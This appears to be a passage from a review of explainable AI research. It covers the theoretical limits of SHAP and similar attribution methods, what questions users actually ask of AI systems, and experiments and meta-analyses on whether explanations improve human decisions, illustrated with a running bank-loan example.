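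The theorem generalises this to methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients both are. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the model's output minus its average output over the reference group. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

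Now suppose someone sees only an attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let $h$ be any rule for deciding, where $h(\phi)$ is the probability of answering "falls" when the attribution is $\phi$. *Specificity* is the chance of correctly answering "rises" for the least favourable rising model, and *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly answering "falls" for the least favourable falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

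$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit. The proof relies on the fact that a flexible class of models contains a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution. For any attribution $\phi$, the class therefore contains both a rising model and a falling model that receive $\phi$. The rule answers "falls" with probability $h(\phi)$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1-h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$. These two bounds add up to 1.

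The theorem also shows that a model can respond strongly to an input with an attribution of zero, so a zero does not establish that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who drew that inference about admission criteria for cancer trials, reading Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models a bank trains. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing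 on images.

These experiments tested changes of up to 10% of an input's range. They give the bank good reason not to tell applicants to raise whichever input has a negative SHAP value, but they do not show that SHAP is useless for other purposes, such as finding inputs worth investigating.

### Credit for inputs unrelated to the outcome

Even an explanation that describes the model correctly can mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues discuss *suppressor variables*, inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but help the model by removing noise from another input. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

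Suppose the model computes a risk score as

$$\text{score}=\text{blood pressure}-100-\tfrac12\,\text{age}$$

In this invented formula, a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 scores 20. If the average patient is 40 and has a blood pressure of 130, the average score is 10. SHAP, treating the inputs as independent, assigns +20 to blood pressure and −10 to age. A doctor might conclude that being older protects against the disease, although people of every age are equally likely to have it.

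In the simplest example that Haufe and colleagues give, $Y$ is the outcome, $X_2$ is a nuisance variable unrelated to it, and $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best model adds the two inputs to recover $Y$, so it gives them equal weight even though $X_2$ alone provides no information about $Y$. They list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors such as $X_2$.

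Deletion tests do not catch this problem. Removing $X_2$ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly appears faithful, and by the usual definition it is, since the model does use $X_2$. The mistake is concluding that an input important to the model must be related to the outcome. People can make the same mistake when reading a simple weighted sum, so a readable model does not prevent it.

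An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a large attribution for sex that a hiring model favours men or women. The model may be using sex to remove differences between men and women from another input. To find out, the auditor has to know how the inputs are related in the data, which SHAP and LIME do not report.

### Correct answers to different questions

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that many of these failures come from using a method to answer the wrong question. Suppose a lending model adds two points for every year in a job, and the applicant has been in theirs for five years, which is also the average. The gradient and the SHAP value for time in the job differ, but both are correct. The gradient is 2, because another year would add two points. The SHAP value is 0, because the applicant's time in the job does not move the score away from the average.

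The disagreement study supports this reply. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Part of this conflict comes from how the methods are defined, since the first pair measures the effect of a small change in the input, while the second also accounts for the input's size.

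The fact that methods answer different questions probably does not explain all of the disagreement between them. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models are harder for every method to approximate. The defence also helps only users who know which question each method answers, and those who chose a method by publication date or intuition were not making that distinction.

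Some methods do come with guarantees. For a weighted sum, SHAP and LIME can recover how the model responds to each input. For a very small change, the gradient is reliable wherever it exists. And for larger changes, the engineer can rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance that $n$ random trials detect an input's effect:

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

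Here $\delta$ is the size of the range searched, $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect that matters, and $L$ a limit on how fast the output can change. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92% without false alarms. The number of trials needed grows quickly when inputs change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another solution, which is to score groups of inputs together. It proves that attributions to individual inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the loan example, a grouped attribution would give −30 to income and debts together instead of dividing the points between them. The applicant would get a true explanation, but with less detail about each input.

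*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a more practical response. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. The engineer would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their explanations still need a separate test of faithfulness.

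### A test that would settle the matter

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a user needs to know, turn it into a precise question, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. For the bank, such a test could run as follows:

1. Choose the question, such as whether the score would reach 50 if the applicant's debts fell by a third. Fix in advance how a reader should get the answer from an explanation.
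2. Generate artificial loan records from known rules. Include duplicate inputs, inputs that matter only in combination, and suppressors.
3. Train many models of the kinds banks use. Find the true answer for each applicant by changing the debts and rerunning the model.
4. Apply the fixed reading rule to each explanation and count the right and wrong answers.
5. Compare the results with guessing, with the plain gradient, and with reruns that use the same amount of computing time.

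Rerunning the model avoids the main weakness of CLEVR-XAI because it establishes what the trained model does, not just what it should have learned. Using the known rules, researchers can also check whether the explanation would lead a reader to correct conclusions about borrowers.

If SHAP clearly beat guessing on models its developers had not seen, critics would have to accept it for that question. If it did no better than guessing, the bank should stop using it to advise applicants, even if it scored well on deletion tests. Bilodeau and colleagues already ran part of this test, for small changes, and SHAP mostly failed. Haufe and colleagues caution that artificial data cannot cover every real setting, so a method that passed would still need to be checked on the bank's own model. The engineer can do this by rerunning a sample of refused applications.

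## Do the methods answer the questions users ask?

Even if SHAP passed that test, its explanation might not answer the applicant's question. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank will still use this model next year gains little from being told, correctly, that their debts lowered their score by 13 points. To judge how well the methods serve people, researchers have to find out what people ask.

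### The XAI question bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the best-known list of questions users ask about AI, the XAI question bank. They started with the kinds of explanation that existing software could produce and worked out which questions each could answer, using question types from earlier research on software that adapts to its user's situation. They then added questions about the model's training data, output and performance, for a total of nine categories.

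| Category | Example from the loan | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What records did the model learn from? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does a score of 30 mean? | A description of the system |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | How does it score people in general? | A global ranking of inputs, or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did I score 30? | Feature attribution, or similar past cases |
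| Why not | Why didn't I score 50? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What would I score with half the debts? | A chart of how the score changes with debts |
| How to be that | What would bring me to 50? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | What could change without costing me an approved loan? | Rules that guarantee the same output |

A list based on the methods will tend to leave out what the methods cannot do. To find the omissions, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and collected 170 questions that users of their products asked or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, 22 concerned a single product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a technical term means, and how other people have fared with the system. 124 is an optimistic count of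 the questions the methods can answer, because a question can fit a category without any method answering it well.

The designers often ranked "why" at the top, and said users mostly asked it after a surprising result. People then usually mean "why not what I expected?", which fits Tim Miller's work on contrastive explanation. The designers struggled to find software that answered this question. One of them worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME could show that a garment's boot cut was the reason it wouldn't sell, but not whether a skinny cut would do better. Another, who worked on deliveries, said users needed to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but they might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

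Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, which is a problem for sceptics who want to give people test results instead of explanations. The designers thought laypeople would struggle to understand an accuracy figure, and that a model might do worse on a customer's data than in testing. Users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for their own purpose.

The designers recalled only three questions about counterfactual cases. Users may not want counterfactual explanations, or they may never have seen a product that offered them. The study can't show which, because the designers were reporting on users secondhand and all worked for one company.

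In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues asked 12 art historians to think aloud while using a program that searches museum collections for similar images. Each used it for their own research for about 25 minutes, without being prompted to talk about explanations. Three researchers then compared the remarks with the questions in the XAI Question Bank and found 11 needs that it lacked. The art historians wanted to know which museum a picture came from, who had built the system, and whether it was learning from their searches. They were confused when it displayed pictures before they had searched for anything. They also asked what particular buttons did, so Sipos and colleagues added a category for the user interface.

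A question about a button arguably has nothing to do with AI, but Sipos and colleagues answer that usability is an essential part of what end users need. Both points seem right, so part of the gap may need no new explanation method. A good help page could answer several of the 11 questions. The question bank was also hard to apply, because the researchers often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

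Studies of other products had similar findings. For *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Haque, Islam and Mikalef held focus groups with 30 people, mostly students, about systems that recommend products, homes and films. The participants wanted short, non-technical explanations with more detail on request, and wanted to know how the company used their personal data. An earlier review of 58 studies, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022), groups end users' needs into four categories: the format of an explanation, its completeness, its accuracy and whether it is up to date. These categories are too broad to help a designer choose a method.

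### Birdwatchers and the Merlin app

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) studied users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In July and August 2022 the researchers interviewed 20 users for about an hour each. They recruited through Twitter and online groups for birdwatching and conservation, then chose people with different levels of knowledge about birds and AI. Some were new to birdwatching and others were experts. Five worked with or studied AI. All but one used the app at least once a week.

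The researchers began each interview by asking how the person used Merlin. They then gave a survey based on the question bank, and finally presented three real identifications from the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four explanations, which the researchers told participants they had made up because they had no access to Merlin's models.

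| Mock-up | What it displayed | How users reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red over the parts of the photo that counted as evidence | Ten found it too coarse, often because it covered the whole bird |
| Examples | Training photos of the species that resembled the user's photo | Easy to grasp, but gave no idea which features mattered |
| Concepts | A list of features such as "long beak", each with a number | Close to how birdwatchers reason, but the features were too general and the numbers confused some people |
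| Prototypes | Boxes linking parts of the photo to parts of training photos | The favourite of 14 users, though some found it cluttered |

In the survey, people said they were curious about almost everything. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said not much, and one preferred not to know. Surveys that only ask whether people would like an explanation probably overstate the demand.

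All 20 did want information that would help them use the app. Eight asked how confident Merlin was in its answer. One wanted it to mark which stretch of a recording contained which bird. Several had already experimented by playing it other animals' sounds, trimming recordings or removing the location to see whether the answer changed. Engineers check explanations in the same way. The birdwatchers could do this because the app let them try as often as they liked, while a loan applicant usually gets one try.

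When shown the mock-ups, 14 people said they would use such explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app, and four to learn how to take photos or recordings that it could identify more easily. Three, all with a strong AI background, wanted to send corrections to the developers. Participants raised these uses in open conversation, so more of them might have agreed with each use if asked directly.

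For people to learn from a model, its explanations have to be faithful, and the model has to rely on features that really distinguish the species, not on the tree trunk behind a woodpecker. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would leave learners with false knowledge. Two others asked whether explanations like these would reflect how the app really worked. That can't be determined from the mock-ups, which only show which forms of explanation people like when they are drawn well. An actual prototype method might produce much messier boxes.

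The participants were also enthusiasts with little at stake. Like the birdwatchers, a rejected loan applicant wants an explanation they can act on, but they don't want to become good at scoring loans.

### Explanations inside organisations

Companies that used explanation methods mostly did not show the explanations to the people affected. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people in about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use such methods, and the rest described how organisations used them. Feature attribution was the most common method, and engineers were the most common audience. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators.

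One of the companies helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a lender started using a model, its risk analysts used Shapley values to check whether the model relied on the same inputs a person would. Loan officers could also see the values, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions about a decision. Applicants could not see them, although the company hoped to change that. They may not have gained much from seeing them, because a typical explanation would attribute 55% of the decision to the applicant's age, which the applicant could neither change nor easily dispute.

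The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often differed from what experts believed, and organisations treated the experts' views as the standard. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some might have leaked private data. A car insurer wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the method kept selecting highly unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium.

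A company that relied on expert opinion would have rejected the accurate heatmap of the horse classifier. The interviews date from 2019. Most of the organisations that had used these methods belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than most organisations.

Data scientists, the main audience, also had trouble with the tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in US census records, then trained models on them to predict who earned more than $50,000. One fault changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless fix for missing values might. The researchers then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the results, some with SHAP and some with a readable additive model. The participants noticed an average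 of 2.5 of six problems. Only four questioned the jump in predicted income at 38. One said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data. For about half of them, the researchers had switched the chart labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds thought it was more ready than not. About half misunderstood the score plotted on the charts, often taking it for the model's prediction, and only 5.6% could accurately describe it on the chart for a single person.

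People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP and found the work less demanding. This favours readable models, but the two tools also draw their charts differently, which may explain some of the advantage. Data scientists with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 researchers and practitioners (76.5%) nevertheless said the explanations in a recent project had helped at least moderately. Feature attribution was again the most common choice, used by 24 of them (70.6%) across 16 techniques. Fifteen (44.1%) had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and the same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Thirteen had trouble fitting the method into their existing work.

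The sample was small and self-selected, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply. Of the 34 respondents, 24 were academics and only six worked in industry. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 44.1% would be compatible with a true figure between about 27% and 61%. Respondents also judged for themselves whether explanations had helped, and only four had run a user study. Such judgments can be wrong. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 but missed most of the faults.

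### The loan questions

The four people in the loan example want different things from the bank's opaque model, and the methods serve some of them much better than others.

| Who asks | Question | Closest method | How good is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What could I change to get the loan? | Counterfactual explanation | Good, if the change is feasible and the bank keeps the model |
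| Applicant | Why did my neighbour get a loan? | SHAP, with the neighbour as the reference applicant | Partial, and it would reveal the neighbour's finances |
| Applicant | Is it right to hold this against me? | None | **No good answer** |
| Loan officer | Did someone mistype an input? | Feature attribution | Partial: it can draw attention to an odd input, which the officer then has to check |
| Loan officer | Is the score right about this person? | Evidence for and against | **No good answer** |
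| Engineer | Does the model rely on an accidental clue? | Attribution, then rerunning the model | Good |
| Engineer | Will these patterns hold next year? | None | **No good answer** |
| Regulator | How does the bank score people in general? | Global summary | Partial, because the summary is approximate |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat people fairly? | None | **No good answer** from an explanation, though an audit can help |

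A readable model would give the regulator an exact answer about how scoring works in general. It would not help much with the four questions that have no good answer, because the answers are not in the model. For example, whether next year's borrowers will behave like last year's depends on the economy, and whether a bank may count a period of illness against someone is a moral and legal matter.

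The officer's question about whether the score is right is probably the most common of the four. The birdwatchers who wanted to know when to trust Merlin were asking it, and so were the clinicians in the Norwegian hospital who compared the model's estimate with their own. Even a perfect account of how the model arrived at 30 would not show that 30 is correct. It can still help an officer who knows something that was not in the model's input, such as that the applicant has just paid off a debt.

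### Four diagnoses

One explanation for the gap is that researchers have built the wrong methods. The designers' trouble with "why not" questions and the birdwatchers' complaints about heatmaps support this. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that researchers develop methods before deciding what the explanations are for and who will use them. But counterfactual methods already existed when Bhatt and colleagues did their interviews, and only one of the eight uses they list, one for engineers, relied on them.

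Better charts would not help if the explanation lacks the answer the user needs. A SHAP value of −13 for debts does not show how much debt the applicant needs to pay off, however clearly the bank displays it. Poor presentation may still be part of the problem, since the data scientists misread the charts even after a tutorial.

A third possibility is that nobody mediates between the engineers and the users. The IBM designers wanted to do this work, but said that they lacked the technical knowledge and that product teams were reluctant to spend time on it. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) responded with a procedure in which a team first collects users' questions, then uses a guide that matches questions to methods. Designers and engineers can use the guide together. The researchers tried the procedure on a system that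 predicts adverse events in healthcare, but one case cannot show that teams produce better explanations by following it.

Finally, people may be asking for things no explanation can provide. That possibility fits the four unanswered loan questions well, but not the question of the applicant who only wants to know what to change.

Existing studies cannot separate these diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues changed the model and the charts together, and Kim and colleagues measured opinions of invented explanations. A better experiment would give refused applicants one question at a time and check their answers by rerunning the model. One group would see an ordinary SHAP chart, and the others would each get one of the following:

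| What the group receives | Diagnosis supported if it does much better than the SHAP chart |
|---|---|
| The same SHAP values in wording that designers have tested | Poor presentation |
| The SHAP chart and an adviser trained to read it | Missing intermediaries |
| A counterfactual explanation | Wrong methods |

A further group would get an adviser who could rerun the model as often as they liked. If these applicants still could not answer a question, probably no explanation of the model could. The experiment would have to cover several questions, because the problem may differ from one to the next. The counterfactual group should do best by a wide margin on "What could I change?", while clearer wording might be enough for "Why did I score 30?"

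The experiment would not detect a bank that could answer applicants' questions but prefers not to. Some of the IBM designers had to weigh explanations against protecting the company's data and avoiding legal or marketing trouble. Others feared that users would reject a system once they saw reasoning they considered wrong. A bank with those worries may withhold a good explanation from applicants even after its designers have made it easy to understand.

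## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Explanations that leave some questions unanswered may still be useful to a bank if they help its loan officers make fewer mistakes. The bank could test this by dividing the officers into three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the model's advice, and a third sees the same advice with SHAP values. The difference between the second and third groups shows what the explanations add. Comparing the third group with the first isn't enough, because the advice alone may account for any improvement.

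*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment in which three such groups predicted people's incomes from census records and whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

### The average effect

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues were the first to pool experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They found that explainable AI improved people's performance overall, but they found no effect from adding explanations to AI predictions. Their analysis covered only nine articles, too few to rule out a small effect.

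Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles containing 33 studies. The comparison with no help covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone covers 7,706. All the tasks had right and wrong answers, such as whether a review was fake. Because some tasks are harder than others, Haag used the *standardised mean difference*, which measures a gain against the ordinary spread of people's scores:

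$$g=J\cdot\frac{\text{mean score with explanations}-\text{mean score without}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

$J$ corrects for small samples and is close to 1 in large ones. If the loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points.

A second way to read $g$ is as the chance that a random person given explanations scores higher than a random person without them. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, this chance is $\Phi(g/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$. If explanations have no effect, the chance is 50%.

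| Explanations and advice compared with | $g$ | 95% interval | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64.3% |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |
| Advice alone, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 53.1% |
| Advice alone, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 52.0% |
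| Advice alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 49.4% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. For the bank's officers, a $g$ of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred, and that may be an overestimate. Four studies had a high risk of bias because of problems such as unclear randomisation, and their average effect was 0.28. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

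The differences between types of explanation are not statistically significant. The types may still differ in how much they help, since the intervals for examples and counterfactuals range from a modest harm to a modest benefit. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task may matter more than its type.

The small average does not seem to come from large successes and failures cancelling out. In the comparison with advice alone, about half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. But removing five unusual results cut that share to 15% and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10.

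### Right and wrong advice

Within a single experiment, explanations can help with some decisions and harm others. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that the AI in earlier experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would have raised their scores, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate than having it advise people.

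In studies with 1,626 users, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

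On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, an example of *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve on those from LIME either.

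Explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot by themselves.

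For yes-or-no decisions, the net effect depends on how often the AI is right. Let $p$ be its accuracy, and suppose explanations raise acceptance of right advice by $a$ and of wrong advice by $b$. Then

$$\text{change in people's accuracy}=p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

If the bank's model is right 80% of the time and explanations make officers 5 points more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice, their accuracy improves by 4 − 1 = 3 points, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is right half the time, the same explanations don't change their accuracy. Part of the small average benefit Haag found could come from explanations persuading people to accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Haag could not test how the AI's accuracy affected the results, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

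Explanations can make people's decisions less accurate. In a lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues, which Haag summarises, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers. LIME attributions changed how they weighed the information about a borrower. This sometimes made them follow wrong predictions more often and do worse than people who saw only the predictions.

Experiments from 2026 had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI, mostly when its predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be chance, but the explanations did not help people catch the errors.

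*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on a harder task, people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. If a bank asked its officers whether explanations helped, they could therefore say yes enthusiastically even if their decisions had not improved.

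### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people don't study the explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people judge an AI's overall competence and take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of it. They tested *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, as when a hospital checklist makes doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis.

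Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide first and then let them revise, another made them click to see the advice, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

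| Result | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. Results did not differ significantly between people who had to decide first and those who had to click or wait for the advice. The experiment also had no group that got advice without an explanation, so forcing may have made people look more closely at the meal rather than the explanation.

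Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organization that lets its staff choose the software might end up with the more harmful version. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. When the AI's advice was wrong, it raised their success on the full task from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, success went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

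### Making advice easier to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may be making a sensible choice when they skip an explanation that takes as much effort to check as doing the task. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

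They tested the idea with 731 people and computer-generated mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. A second experiment gave the path in words, such as "left, up, right". These directions contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who got them over-relied as much as people who got no explanation.

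The researchers then turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes even easier to see. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, raising the reward for each solved maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

The experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and recognising a wall takes no expertise. When a lending model is wrong about an applicant, however, its SHAP values may look ordinary.

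Fok and Weld (2023) generalised this contrast in *In Search of Verifiability*. They hypothesised that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they help the person verify the AI's answer. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review cannot prove that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may condemn the film in the last line.

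They listed 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and complementary performance did not occur. In five, including the mazes, the explanation allowed verification and complementary performance occurred. The other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, had complementary performance without verification, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence.

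The pattern fits the hypothesis well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people decide more accurately than advice alone and still leave them less accurate than the AI. The hypothesis would be more convincing if researchers classified the explanations before running an experiment and then predicted the result correctly.

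*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents behind the AI's verdict as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They also found explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very confident, although that was when they needed the least help.

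If Fok and Weld are right, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not improve an individual decision. An unfaithful one could help if it let the person check the answer. For example, a program might find the exit of a maze by one method and then draw a path unrelated to its search. The path would misdescribe how the program found the exit, but a person could still use it to verify that the exit was reachable.

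### What a loan officer can verify

An explanation can help a loan officer spot a mistyped income, but the officer still cannot verify in advance that the applicant will default.

Over-reliance is hard to measure because it is usually defined as accepting an AI prediction that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who accepted both predictions relied properly on the AI in one case and over-relied on it in the other.

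Some researchers prefer to judge people's strategy for using a model. The strategy is sound if people follow the model when it is more likely to be right than they are, and their own judgment otherwise, given what they can know at the time. A similar aim is *calibrated trust*, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. A loan officer with calibrated trust would follow a bank's model closely on ordinary salaried applicants and be more cautious about a type of business the model had rarely seen. An explanation might show the officer that a case is unusual, but a simple warning might do the same.

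### Trials with doctors

Most of these experiments used laypeople. Experts know more about the task, so an explanation might help them spot obviously bad reasoning. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen, for instance when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect it to be rare, because an AI's reasoning can look credible when its answer is wrong, or strange when its answer is right.

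Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations improve decisions in a trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They received AI advice, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

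According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
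|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which is consistent with a useful effect but not with a full recovery of the lost accuracy. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation conveys. For example, a doctor who sees a highlighted bone may not realise that the model is estimating the patient's age.

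Other trials with specialists have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

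*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the best recent result. In the study, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The score is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless lesions. The gain was statistically significant, though 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better. All 76 worked under both conditions, so practice may have influenced the result. Haag excluded studies of this design for that reason.

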